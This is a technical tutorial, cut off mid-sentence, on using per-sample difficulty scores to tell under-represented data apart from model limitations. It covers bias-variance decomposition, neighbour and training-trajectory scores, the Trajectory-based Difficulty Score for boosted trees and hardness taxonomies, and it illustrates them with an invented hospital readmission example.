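# Using per-sample difficulty scores to tell under-represented data from model limitations

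## The possible causes of an error and why they call for different remedies

A per-sample difficulty score ranks cases by how likely a trained model is to err on them, or how badly. Practitioners use these scores to find the cases that go wrong most often, see what those cases have in common, and decide what to do about them. Much of this work concerns tabular data, meaning rows of records such as hospital files, loan applications or census returns. The standard tool for such data is the gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a sum of many small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport note in *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) that even the best ensembles leave a "long tail" of poorly predicted rows, and many users judge a model by its worst segment.

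When a model fails far more often on one group of similar cases than on the rest, its owner can buy more examples of that kind, switch to another model, measure something new about each case, or have a person handle those cases instead. The right remedy depends on why the model fails on that group. For example, if a hospital's records lack the information needed to predict a group's outcomes, buying 2,000 more labelled records for that group will not reduce the error.

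The features of a case are the recorded facts about it, such as age or a blood test result, and its label is the outcome to predict. Training searches for a model whose predictions fit the labels of a set of examples. A loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. It can be the squared difference between the two or, for yes/no predictions, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, in which case the average loss is the error rate. A model can fit its training examples too closely, so practitioners measure error on held-out data, which are labelled cases they kept out of training.

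### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh training set of the same size from the same source. For a case with features x, the resulting models will give somewhat different predictions f̂(x). Write f̄(x) for their average, y for the actual outcome, and y\*(x) for the average outcome among all cases with exactly those features. Then

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = E[(y − y\*(x))²] + (y\*(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²]

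or, in words, expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance. To derive it, write y − f̂ as (y − y\*) + (y\* − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂) and square the sum. The cross terms average to zero, because outcomes scatter evenly around y\*, predictions scatter evenly around f̄, and the scatter of a new case has nothing to do with which training set the model happened to get.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) illustrate variance, the least intuitive of these terms, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They fitted 100 logistic regressions, which are simple yes/no models, on different subsamples of one dataset about reoffending. All 100 models gave the same answer for one person, but they split so evenly for another that the prediction was effectively random. Cooper and colleagues point out that a training process can also produce the same wrong answer for someone every time, which is bias without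 variance.

With error rates, the terms no longer simply add up. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos defines bias for yes/no predictions by majority vote. Bias is 0 if most of the retrained models give the best available answer and 1 if most do not. Variance is the share of models that disagree with the majority. For a patient whose outcome is certain, if 30% of the models are wrong, bias is 0, variance is 0.3 and the expected error is 30%. If 70% are wrong, variance is still 0.3 but bias is 1, and variance is subtracted from bias to give an expected error of 0.7, or 70%. Using the models' majority vote as the prediction would eliminate the error in the first case but make it certain in the second. Steadier predictions therefore do not guarantee a lower error rate in a hard group (a set of cases with high difficulty scores and similar features).

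### From the terms to the remedies

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into variance, bias and noise, and matches each term to a remedy. A group with high variance needs more training examples. High bias suggests that the model is not flexible enough to fit the group, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. High noise means that the outcome varies among cases with identical recorded features, so neither more examples nor a different model helps.

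Noise in this sense depends on which variables were measured. Chen and colleagues treat it as the effect of unobserved variables, so adding a feature can make part of it predictable. A plausible example is their income model for US census data, which missed 41% of the women in managerial jobs who earned over $50,000 but only 16% of the men. In other occupations the gap was much smaller, 54% against 46%. They suggest that the available features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might close the gap, though they did not collect any to test this.

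Wrong labels pull the model towards wrong answers during training and make correct predictions look like errors in the held-out data. If a clerk miscodes one outcome in ten at random, a perfect model will have a measured error rate of 10%. Difficulty scores may not reveal the problem, since Lavi and colleagues report that their score performs poorly on randomly mislabelled rows.

| Cause | Where it mostly shows | What helps | What is mostly wasted |
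|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Variance | More labelled cases from the group | A more flexible model, which can add variance |
| Model limitation | Bias | Another model or training procedure | More rows of the same kind |
| Missing feature | Noise | Measuring the variable | More rows, another model |
| Wrong labels | Noise, and bias or variance through training | Checking and correcting labels | More rows with the same fault |
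| Plain chance | Noise | Abstaining (returning no prediction), or accepting the error | Everything else |

A hard group in real data will often have several of these causes at once. In a study of hospital deaths based on the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, Chen and colleagues found that error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. At that point they suggested considering collecting more features or more data, but they could not tell from the gap alone which was needed.

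### Meek's classification

Another approach is to start from a single wrong prediction and ask what would fix it. In *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, Meek (2016) does this by adding the case to the training set with its correct label, retraining the model, and examining the result.

- If the new model gets every training example right, including the added one, the original mistake was a *boundary error*. The model had simply not seen enough to know where the line runs.
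- If some model of this type could fit all the examples but training did not pick it, there is a *learner error*. Either the search stopped short of the best fit, or the loss itself favours a model that gets the case wrong.
- If no model of this type could fit all the examples, there is a *representation error*. The features may fail to tell two different cases apart, or the model family may be too simple.
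- A *mislabelling error* is a wrong label in the training set that the model has faithfully reproduced.

Meek proves that every prediction error falls under at least one of these headings, and the proof mostly just goes through the branches above. The scheme extends an informal 2015 list by Amershi and colleagues, which covered insufficient data, deficient features and mislabelled data.

The most useful result for diagnosis is that no automatic procedure can in general separate wrong labels from missing features. If a model cannot distinguish two patients with different labels, one label may be wrong, or the data may omit a fact that distinguishes them. Someone who knows the patients has to check. To reduce this work, Meek proposes showing that person a minimal set of conflicting examples. For a linear model, the number of examples in this set never exceeds the number of features plus two.

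The retraining experiment is less useful now that very flexible models can memorise almost any example. Nearly every mistake would be classed as a boundary error, including mistakes due to pure chance. The scheme also assumes that each case has one right answer, so it has no category for chance errors. Error on *other* held-out cases from the same group is a much better guide to the cause than whether a model can learn one added example.

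### Why the map is imperfect

Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that bias can't be blamed solely on the model, or variance solely on the data. Bias has two parts. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best model in the chosen family, and no amount of data closes it. Estimation bias is the systematic distance between that best model and what training produces on average from a finite sample.

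Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, is a common source of estimation bias. Brown and Ali use the example of ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty of strength λ on large coefficients. With a single feature scaled so that its average square is 1, the coefficient fitted to n rows averages n/(n + λ) times its true value. If λ is 100, the model recovers on average 80% of the effect with 400 rows and about 98% with 4,000. The shortfall is bias in both cases, but more data nearly removes it, so high bias in a small group does not by itself mean that the model must be replaced.

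The opposite mistake, overlooking a real limit of the model family, is also possible. Brown and Ali experimented with decision trees of increasing depth and saw the bias fall to zero while the approximation error stayed above zero. This can happen because the average of many trees can be more complex than any single tree, so estimation bias can be negative and offset the approximation error.

Variance also has more than one source. Two neural networks trained on identical data will differ because of their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) show in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, an early draft they have since replaced, that using more computing time to train m networks separately and average them divides this part of the variance by m but does not change the part due to the training sample.

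Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, list five sources of error that are reducible in principle: approximation error, estimation bias, randomness in the training sample, randomness in the training run, and differences between the training data and the cases the model is used on. A user can't safely identify the source from the model's own uncertainty estimates, because Jiménez and colleagues find bias that appears as noise in such estimates. However, *Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that calibrated estimates are trustworthy locally.

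It therefore makes sense to define a model limitation practically, as error that another model or training procedure would remove but more data of the same kind would not. Under that definition, the ridge shortfall above counts mostly as a shortage of data, although a weaker penalty would also reduce it. A *group learning curve*, which tracks a group's held-out error as its training rows increase, can show which kind of error the group has.

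### Rare regions and absent ones

A coverage gap is a region where the model errs because training examples are few or missing. There are two kinds, and they behave quite differently. The training set has a few examples from a rare region and none from an absent region.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, show what extra data does in the rare case. They fitted a curve with a common type of small neural network, whose output consists of straight pieces joined at corners. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the error about eightfold, from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12. The network already had most of the capacity it needed, and it used the additional points to place the corners.

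Rocha and colleagues give a bound in which the number of straight pieces needed for an error of ε grows like ε^(−d/2), where d is the number of features that matter. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many pieces with two features and 32 times as many with ten. This is a worst case, and real data usually needs fewer pieces, but it suggests why a few hundred rows can be plenty for one group and far too few for another.

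Outside the data, a network of this type continues its outermost straight piece, so it still returns a prediction. Rocha and colleagues review earlier work proving that the network's confidence can grow without limit as cases get further from the data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a milder pattern, in which predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the case. Both patterns probably occur, depending on the network and on how the new cases differ. The model has learned nothing about the absent region in either pattern, so its predictions there will be good only if the true relationship happens to continue the way the model does.

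Regions missing from the training data are also easy to overlook, because a held-out set split from the same pool is missing them too. Finding errors there requires collecting and labeling cases from actual use.

### An invented example

A hypothetical hospital, whose numbers are reused in later sections, trains a model on 20,000 patient records to predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month. On an audit set of 10,000 held-out cases from actual use, the model has an error rate of 30% in each of three patient groups and 5% for everyone else.

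| Group | Training rows | Share of training | Audit cases | Share of use | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 2% | 500 | 5% | 30% | 150 |
| B | 4,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 20% | 30% | 600 |
| C | 400 | 2% | 200 | 2% | 30% | 60 |
| Everyone else | 15,200 | 76% | 7,300 | 73% | 5% | 365 |
| All | 20,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 100% | 11.75% | 1,175 |

Overall error is about 11.8%. The three groups make up 27% of use and 69% of the errors, so the hospital has good reason to start with them. But the same 30% error rate could have very different causes. Perhaps three in ten patients with identical records come back, in which case the best possible prediction is "no" for all of them, which is wrong 30% of the time. Perhaps the records fully determine the outcome, but every retrained model fails on the same 30% of patients because it cannot represent the rule they follow. Or perhaps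 each retrained model fails on a different 30% because there are too few training rows to learn the rule.

The row counts only hint at the cause of each group's errors. Group A is under-represented, with 2% of the training data but 5% of the use. Group C also has 400 rows, but its share of the training data matches its share of the use. Whether 400 rows are enough depends on how complicated the group is, and A and C may differ in that. Group B has 4,000 rows, so a shortage of data is less likely there but still possible.

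## How to score the difficulty of each sample

The hospital example began with three predefined groups. A real hospital would start with only 10,000 audit cases and an overall error rate of 11.75%, so it would need a difficulty score for each case before it could look for patterns among the hard ones.

The simplest difficulty score is the model's loss on the sample. Suppose the model gives a patient a 30% chance of coming back. If the patient returns, the squared error is 0.7² = 0.49, and if not, it is 0.3² = 0.09. Two patients with identical records can therefore get very different scores even when the 30% is exactly right. Because a single loss depends so heavily on chance, many difficulty scores estimate the expected loss instead. If the 30% is right, the expected loss here is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

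Much of the research on difficulty scores comes from curriculum learning, which starts training with easy samples and adds harder ones later. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026) sorts the scores by whether they need information about the task and whether they need a model. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) separates scores that need the correct label from those that do not, a distinction that matters more for a model already in use. The hospital can use either kind to search for hard groups among its audit patients, because it knows their outcomes. When a patient goes home today, the outcome is not yet known, so only a label-free score can help the hospital decide whether to abstain on that patient.

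| Kind of score | What it needs | On a new, unlabelled case |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing neighbours | The label, other labelled cases, a measure of distance | Shows only how evenly the neighbours split |
| Loss, forgetting or margin during training | The label, and access to training or to saved stages of the model | Does not work |
| Disagreement among models | Several trained models | Works |
| Second model that predicts the loss | Held-out labelled cases to fit it on | Works |

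### Neighbour scores

The k-disagreeing neighbours (kDN) score is the share of a sample's k most similar samples that have a different label. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) credits it to Smith and colleagues (2014). For example, suppose k is 5 and a patient returned to hospital within a month. If two of the five most similar patients also returned and three did not, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. If the patient had stayed at home, the same neighbours would give 2/5 = 0.4. When a patient's outcome is unknown, only the split among the neighbours is available. A three-to-two split is as even as five neighbours allow, so this patient would count as difficult whatever the outcome.

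kDN needs no trained model, but it does need a sensible measure of distance. Kwon, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the prediction difficulty of individual cases in a dataset*, point out that categories do not provide one. It is unclear, for example, whether a heart ward is closer to a surgical ward or to a maternity ward. In a sparse region the five nearest patients may not be similar at all. A patient of a kind that the training data lacks can get a reassuring score of 0 because five quite different patients happen to share the same outcome.

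Comparing images pixel by pixel is even cruder. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool that computes neighbour disagreement on the raw pixels and at each layer of the network. The tool also reports prediction depth, which is roughly the layer from which a vote among the neighbours matches the network's final answer. A later layer indicates a harder image.

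The evidence for kDN is mixed. According to *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018), Smith and colleagues found that it correlated better than other measures with how likely a range of methods were to misclassify a sample. But when Lavi and colleagues tested it against the errors of boosted trees, it came last among the classification scores, with a rank correlation of 0.549. Both results may well be right, since one particular tree ensemble can correctly classify a sample that many other methods get wrong. Ties also lower kDN's result in a ranking test, because five neighbours allow only six different scores.

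### Scores recorded during training

In *Difficulty Estimation with Action Scores for Computer Vision Tasks*, Arriaga, Palacio and Valdenegro-Toro score a sample by adding up its loss over all epochs, or passes through the training data. Suppose one sample has losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 over three epochs, and another has losses of 2.0, 1.1 and 0.1. Both end at the same loss, but their totals are 0.8 and 3.2 because the network took much longer to learn the second sample.

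Arriaga and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The pictures with the highest totals showed objects in unusual poses, were ambiguous, or had wrong labels. The hardest test picture was a cat lying flat, and its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer were all ships. When the researchers gave random labels to 10% of the training pictures, those pictures had clearly higher totals than the rest.

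*Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes several related scores. Forgetting is the number of times the model's answer for a sample changes from right to wrong during training. The margin is the probability the model gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class, averaged over training. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the margin is 0.1. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

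All these scores compare the model's output with the label, so they cannot be computed for new patients, whose labels are not yet known. They also require access to the training process, which a hospital that bought a finished network would not have. Boosted trees are more convenient because the finished model contains every stage of its training. For example, ignoring all but the first 50 trees recovers the model as it stood at that stage.

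### Disagreement among several models

Cooper and colleagues' 100 logistic regressions split evenly in their predictions for one person and agreed about another, and how much they disagree about each person is already a difficulty score. Mickus and colleagues define disagreement, which can be computed without labels, as one minus the share of models that give the most common answer, so a seven-to-three vote scores 0.3.

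This approach misses mistakes that all the models share. If ten models all wrongly predict that a patient will stay at home, their disagreement is 0. Arriaga and colleagues found such cases when they compared summed loss with the uncertainty of 20 networks combined, where some pictures had a high total loss although the networks were collectively quite certain.

Kwon and colleagues deal with shared mistakes by bringing the label back in. They leave one case out, train 100 networks on the other cases, and take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 100 predicted probabilities. For a yes/no outcome y, coded 1 or 0,

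difficulty = ½ × (σ / 0.289 + |y − μ|)

where 0.289 is the standard deviation of probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose μ is 0.7 and σ is 0.2. If the patient came back, the score is ½ × (0.69 + 0.30) ≈ 0.50, and if not, it is ½ × (0.69 + 0.70) ≈ 0.70. The price is high, since every left-out case needs its own 100 networks. Scoring the hospital's 10,000 audit cases this way would take a million of them. Item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of test questions from many test-takers' results, also needs to know which answers were right.

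A score computed without labels cannot safely replace one that uses them. Mickus and colleagues compared scores from 29 models on language datasets and found that scores that used the correct answer tended to conflict with scores that did not. Many of the scores were correlated, but the relationships were neither linear nor monotonic, meaning that a higher value on one score did not always go with a higher value on another.

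### A second model that predicts the loss

Another way to score new cases is to train a second model to recognise where the first one fails. Kwon and colleagues divide the data into five equal parts. They train model A on two parts and use it to predict the next two. They then train model B to identify, from the features, which of those predictions were wrong, and use it to give each case in the fifth part a probability of error. They rotate the parts until every case has a score. Once trained on labelled data, model B can score cases that have no labels.

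When model A predicts a probability p, it implies a forecast of its own squared error, p(1 − p). *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that model B can improve on this forecast only where model A is miscalibrated on some group that model B can identify. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance turn out positive. Multicalibration requires this within every group that a chosen class of rules can pick out.

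For example, suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 10% chance of returning, but 30% of them return. The model's own forecast of its squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while the true average is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. A second model that learns to predict 0.25 for this group is more accurate than the first model's forecast, but its prediction can also be used to repair the first model, by raising the 10% to 30%. After that repair, the forecast and the true average are both 0.21, so the second model no longer has an advantage. The repair corrects the probabilities without changing any yes/no answer, so the group's error rate stays at 30%.

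At p = 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so a second model cannot add anything there, even if 0.5 is badly wrong. In experiments with several types of model, Gollakota and colleagues found that the second model's advantage grew with the first model's multicalibration error and was larger in subgroups with worse calibration. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives the corresponding result for errors scored as right or wrong.

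A second model has a better chance of predicting where the first will fail if it is given features that the first was not. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of an X-ray model trained on data from many hospitals. A single hospital could not retrain the model, but it might have doctors' observations and patients' histories, which a second model could use to predict where the X-ray model is likely to fail.

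### Why scores must come from held-out predictions

Because a flexible model can memorise its training rows, its loss on them shows little about their difficulty. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) reports that several scores ranked pictures similarly, but that after 180 epochs one network's training loss no longer correlated with the others. In *Does the Definition of Difficulty Matter?*, Rampp, Milling and colleagues (2024) report that the losses after training on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures took only 17,424 distinct values. 5,164 pictures had the same loss, because numerical precision is too limited to distinguish losses that small.

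Cross-fitting gives every row a held-out score without permanently setting any data aside. The hospital could split its 20,000 training rows into five parts of 4,000, train five models that each omit one part, and score each part with the model that wasn't trained on it. If some patients have several rows, all of a patient's rows should go in the same part so that no model scores a patient whose other rows it was trained on.

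The scores will be slightly pessimistic for small groups. Each of the five models trains on only about 320 of the 400 rows from group C, so if more rows would reduce the error there, the full model will do slightly better than these scores suggest. Splitting the data into more parts shrinks this difference but requires more training runs. Rampp and colleagues used three parts. The C-score requires far more runs. It measures how consistently models classify a picture correctly when trained without it, across training subsets of many sizes, and the published C-scores for CIFAR-10 required training 18,000 models.

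A second model's predictions likewise count as evidence only on cases that neither model trained on, which requires splitting the data into at least three parts.

### The Trajectory-based Difficulty Score

Lavi and colleagues designed the Trajectory-based Difficulty Score (TDS) for boosted trees. The score comes from a second model of the kind just described, but this one takes the stages of the first model's prediction as inputs instead of the original features.

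The method first records the running total of the ensemble after each tree. For a case x and an ensemble of T trees this gives the trajectory F₁(x), F₂(x), …, F_T(x). In a yes/no task the totals are log-odds, where 0 means an even chance and negative numbers favour "no". On an easy case the trees' corrections shrink and the total settles. On a hard case the trees keep pushing in opposite directions. Here are two invented patients and an ensemble of only six trees:

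| Patient | Running total after each tree | Sign switches | Final probability of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.5, −1.0, −1.4, −1.7, −1.8, −1.9 | 0 | 13% |
| Hard | −0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 | 4 | 43% |

The method then reduces each trajectory to a few features, including its standard deviation, its largest departure from the starting value, the number of sign switches, the longest stretch in one direction, and the area under its absolute value. Other features compare the first 30% of the trees with the last 20%. A trajectory that is still changing near its end suggests that the ensemble's prediction has not stabilized.

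Next, a regressor learns to predict the squared error from these features, using labelled cases that the ensemble did not train on. Finally, the method converts the regressor's output to a rank between 0 and 1. A score of 0.93 means 93% of the cases used for fitting had a predicted error no higher than this case's.

Because of that last step, the score is not a probability of error. About 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 audit cases would score above 0.9 no matter how good the model was. A hospital that wants to know how large the errors are should keep the regressor's raw output.

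Lavi and colleagues tested TDS on nine classification and ten regression datasets (regression predicts a number, such as a house price). They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for fitting the score and 20% for testing, and repeated the split ten times. The table gives average correlations between score and error for ensembles of 100 trees. Rank correlation compares only the order of the cases, while linear correlation also depends on the sizes of the errors.

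| Score | Classification, rank | Classification, linear | Regression, rank | Regression, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDS | 0.904 | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.239 |
| Dynamic instance hardness | 0.756 | 0.771 | – | – |
| Class overlap | 0.724 | 0.742 | – | – |
| kDN | 0.549 | 0.629 | 0.426 | 0.544 |
| Random-forest variance | – | – | 0.519 | 0.635 |
| Quantile-forest interval width | – | – | 0.420 | 0.422 |
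| Cook's distance | – | – | 0.374 | 0.193 |

In classification, TDS had a clearly higher rank correlation than the other scores, although its lead shrank with larger ensembles, to 0.841 against 0.749 at 1,000 trees. In regression, it did about as well as kDN and worse than random-forest variance, which measures how much the independently grown trees in a random forest disagree about a case.

The low linear correlations are less bad than they look, because ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are not. If 10% of cases had an error of 1 and the rest had an error of 0, even a score that ranked every failure above every success would have a linear correlation of only 0.52 with the error. Still, 0.375 against 0.771 is a large gap, which is a reason not to treat differences in TDS as differences in the size of the error.

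Whether these results carry over to new patients depends on whether the scores were computed using labels. TDS can take a second trajectory as input, the loss after each tree. Computing that loss requires the correct label, and its final value is the error that the score has to predict. Lavi and colleagues describe this trajectory as optional. They use the same default setting in every experiment except active learning (choosing which new rows to label) in regression. The setting's name suggests that it includes the loss trajectory, but they write elsewhere that it does not. The correlations in the table therefore appear to come from the prediction trajectory alone, which is also the only one in their step-by-step algorithm.

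On that reading, 0.904 is a fair indication of how well TDS would rank new cases that resemble the test data. TDS's lead over kDN in classification is also more impressive, because kDN uses the label of the case it scores. Random-forest variance does not use that label either, and it ranked regression errors better than TDS did.

The loss trajectory may add little. In regression with 1,000 trees, leaving it out made active learning up to 2% worse on two datasets and better on a third, which has noisy labels. The published correlations don't include a comparison with the most obvious baseline, the model's own confidence. A hospital using TDS at discharge would have to leave out the loss trajectory, and it should measure the correlation on its own audit cases.

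### How far the scores agree

A ranking is of little use if it changes whenever someone retrains the model. Kwok and colleagues trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Scores varied between runs, generally most for the hardest pictures. Even after averaging over five runs, the typical picture moved by 3% to 10% of the whole ranking between one set of five runs and another, depending on the score. In a list of 10,000 patients, that is 300 to 1,000 places. When Kwok and colleagues split the pictures into a harder and an easier half, 5% to 20% of them switched halves.

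Rampp and colleagues compared difficulty scores between training runs that differed in one respect. When only the seed differed, the rank correlation between two runs on CIFAR-10 was 0.51 for the loss after training, 0.68 for the cross-fitted loss and 0.76 for the share of epochs with a correct answer. When only the network architecture differed, the correlations fell to 0.43, 0.63 and 0.56. The high correlation for the share of correct epochs is partly an artefact, because more than a third of the pictures had the same score and they ordered ties by position in the dataset, which is the same in every run.

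Different scores nevertheless seem to measure much the same thing. Kwok and colleagues found that a single component accounted for about 85% of the variation across their scores. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion after separating signal from noise. It defines a score's reliability as the share of the differences between samples that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the reliability of one run was 0.58 for the size of the prediction error early in training and 0.84 for how much the correct class's probability fluctuates across epochs. The two scores correlated at 0.64 when they came from different runs, and at 0.88 after a correction for noise.

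Li and Ni also found that two scores from the same run share some of that run's noise, which makes them appear to agree more than they do. So if a summed loss and a forgetting count from one training run both rate a sample as hard, their agreement is only weak evidence that it is.

Averaging over runs helps in a predictable way. If one run has reliability ρ, the average of K runs has reliability

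ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

so five runs raise 0.58 to 0.87 and 0.84 to 0.96. For language models there is a further source of noise, and *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) traces about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds to scoring each question on too few sampled answers.

Difficulty scores depend on the choice of model even after averaging. Kwok and colleagues found many pictures whose difficulty differed reliably between network types. With most scores, the eight most sensitive pictures were enough to tell two architectures apart without error. A list of hard cases is therefore specific to the model that produced it, and a hospital that switches models should score its cases again.

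All these measurements come from neural networks, mostly on images. Scores from boosted trees on patient records may well be steadier, and a few retraining runs are enough to check. Group averages should also be steadier than individual scores. If the noise in 200 patients' scores is independent, their average has about one-fourteenth of the noise of a single score. But retraining can shift a whole group's scores together, so comparing the group averages across seeds is also worthwhile.

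### Choosing a score

If the outcomes are known, the cross-fitted loss, averaged over about five seeds, is the best score to start with. It measures difficulty for the model in use and requires no assumption about which cases are similar. Adding kDN takes little compute when the features are few and numeric. The summed loss is more useful for finding mislabeled training rows.

If the outcomes are unknown, the first score to try is p(1 − p), which takes no extra work. Disagreement among five or ten models, a second model, or label-free TDS for boosted trees is worth the added effort only if it finds errors that p(1 − p) misses on labelled cases not used to fit either score.

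Rank correlation alone is a poor test of a difficulty score, because most cases are easy and their order hardly matters. Counting the errors among the highest-scoring cases is a better test. In the hospital's audit set, 1,000 patients picked at random would include about 118 errors, and if errors were fully predictable, the top 1,000 would all be errors. A score that put 400 errors in the top 1,000 would be more useful than one that put 300 there, even if the second had a higher rank correlation.

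## What a difficulty score can and cannot say about the cause

Suppose the hospital sorts its 10,000 audit patients by loss and examines four near the top of the list. The model gave each a 10% chance of returning, and the records show that all four returned. Each therefore has a squared error of 0.81, but the errors have different causes. The first patient never returned, and a clerk entered someone else's visit under the wrong number. The second belongs to a group in which one in ten patients returns. The third is a 35-year-old man with prostate cancer, which the training data contains almost only in old men. The fourth is a child, and the hospital trained its model on adults. The hospital should correct the first patient's label, accept the error on the second, look for more patients like the third, and not use the model on children.

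### A taxonomy of hard samples

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) sorts hard samples by how they differ from ordinary ones. A hard sample may have the wrong label, features that fall outside the data distribution, or features that fall in a sparse part of it. Most of the hospital examples in this table are invented.

| Type | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
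| Uniform mislabelling | Every wrong label is equally likely | A clerk mistypes outcomes at random |
| Asymmetric mislabelling | The chance of a wrong label depends on the true label | The records miss returns to another hospital |
| Instance-specific mislabelling | That chance also depends on the features | The records miss them mostly for patients who live near the other hospital |
| Near out-of-distribution | Features lie slightly outside the data | A new laboratory machine reads too high |
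| Far out-of-distribution | Features have little to do with the data | Children in a dataset of adults |
| Atypical | Features are rare but valid | A young man with prostate cancer |

Formally, an out-of-distribution sample comes from a region with zero probability in the source of the data, while an atypical sample comes from a region with small but positive probability. These are roughly the absent and rare regions of a coverage gap. Seedat and colleagues suggest detecting out-of-distribution samples as likely anomalies and perhaps filtering them out, but keeping atypical samples and possibly collecting more. Filtering makes sense for corrupted rows, but it does not help with real cases that will keep occurring, such as children arriving at a hospital.

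The taxonomy has no category for the patient whose return was due to chance. Data-IQ, one of the methods in the benchmark, is designed to identify such ambiguous cases. It averages p(1 − p) over training, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If p stays at 0.5, the average is 0.25, which marks the sample as ambiguous. If p stays at 0.05, the model's predictions confidently contradict the label, and the average is only about 0.05. Such a sample can still be either mislabelled or rare and valid.

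### What the benchmark found

To test the scores, Seedat and colleagues planted hard samples of a known type in a clean dataset, trained a network on it, and checked whether each scoring method ranked the planted samples above the rest. They ran 13 methods on eight hardness types, in over 14,000 combinations of method, type, dataset, network, random seed and share of planted samples. Most runs used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because under 0.5% of their original labels are wrong. Other runs used tabular data, including records of diabetes patients, and chest X-rays.

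The methods detected uniform mislabelling and far out-of-distribution samples much more easily than instance-specific mislabelling and atypical samples. The types that are harder to detect are also the ones a hospital's data is most likely to contain, but earlier research had mostly tested the easy ones. Seedat and colleagues reviewed 18 published methods, and none had come with a quantitative test on atypical samples.

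The methods that performed best overall tracked the probability or margin of the recorded label during training. Methods in the same broad class did not differ significantly from one another, so choosing carefully among them is probably not worthwhile. All the methods got worse as the share of hard samples approached one half, and Seedat and colleagues recommend using them only when that share is low.

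The researchers made the atypical samples by magnifying pictures or shifting them so that part was cut off. A network may still recognise a magnified cat without difficulty, and a score meant to find errors should then rank that cat as easy. The benchmark therefore shows that a list of high scorers will miss many rare samples, but it does not measure how many of the model's errors on rare samples the list will miss. Seedat and colleagues also say that these methods cannot identify which type of hardness a dataset contains.

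Even retraining without a sample does not settle whether it is rare or mislabelled. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe Feldman's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model predicts a sample's recorded label when trained with the sample, minus the probability when trained without it. A young cancer patient with a correct label and an ordinary patient with a wrong one would both score 0.9 if models trained with them always gave the recorded label and models trained without them gave it 10% of the time. Li and colleagues find that research still tends to treat rare and mislabelled samples alike. They warn that privacy methods designed to stop a model from memorising noise also stop it from memorising valid rare samples, which makes the model less fair.

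### Why the trajectory score does not separate causes

Lavi and colleagues do not split their Trajectory-based Difficulty Score by cause, calling such a split "theoretically problematic and practically challenging". Where patients with similar records have different outcomes, successive trees push the prediction in opposite directions. Where there are few patients, the trees' corrections are inconsistent because they are based on little data. Either could produce a trajectory that changes sign four times. Lavi and colleagues consider the combined score useful because both kinds of uncertainty are good reasons to abstain. This is true, but only a shortage of patients is a reason to collect more data.

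The trajectories also explain why the score is weak on random label errors. Suppose a patient is wrongly recorded as having come back, while all similar patients stayed at home. Based on those patients, the trees confidently predict "no" and the trajectory settles smoothly, so the predicted difficulty is low although the measured error is high. In a sense the low score is right, because the model will predict the next such patient correctly, but it does not help find the wrong label.

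The evidence for this weakness is thin. It comes from an experiment on about 30,000 Russian housing records whose labels are reputed to be noisy. When the trees were deeper, the score did not consistently outperform other ways of choosing training rows. Nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the experiment does not measure how often the score misses a label error.

Systematic label errors can be even harder to notice. If one ward's software records every return as "did not return", the trees learn the mistake. Their predictions then agree with audit labels that contain the same mistake, so the loss is low, the patients look easy, and no score that relies on those labels will reveal the problem.

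### Splitting uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts

An obvious repair is to replace the single score with two numbers, one for error that more knowledge would remove and one for error that it would not. Researchers call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The usual method trains several models and applies a standard identity for the variance of a prediction ŷ for a case with features x:

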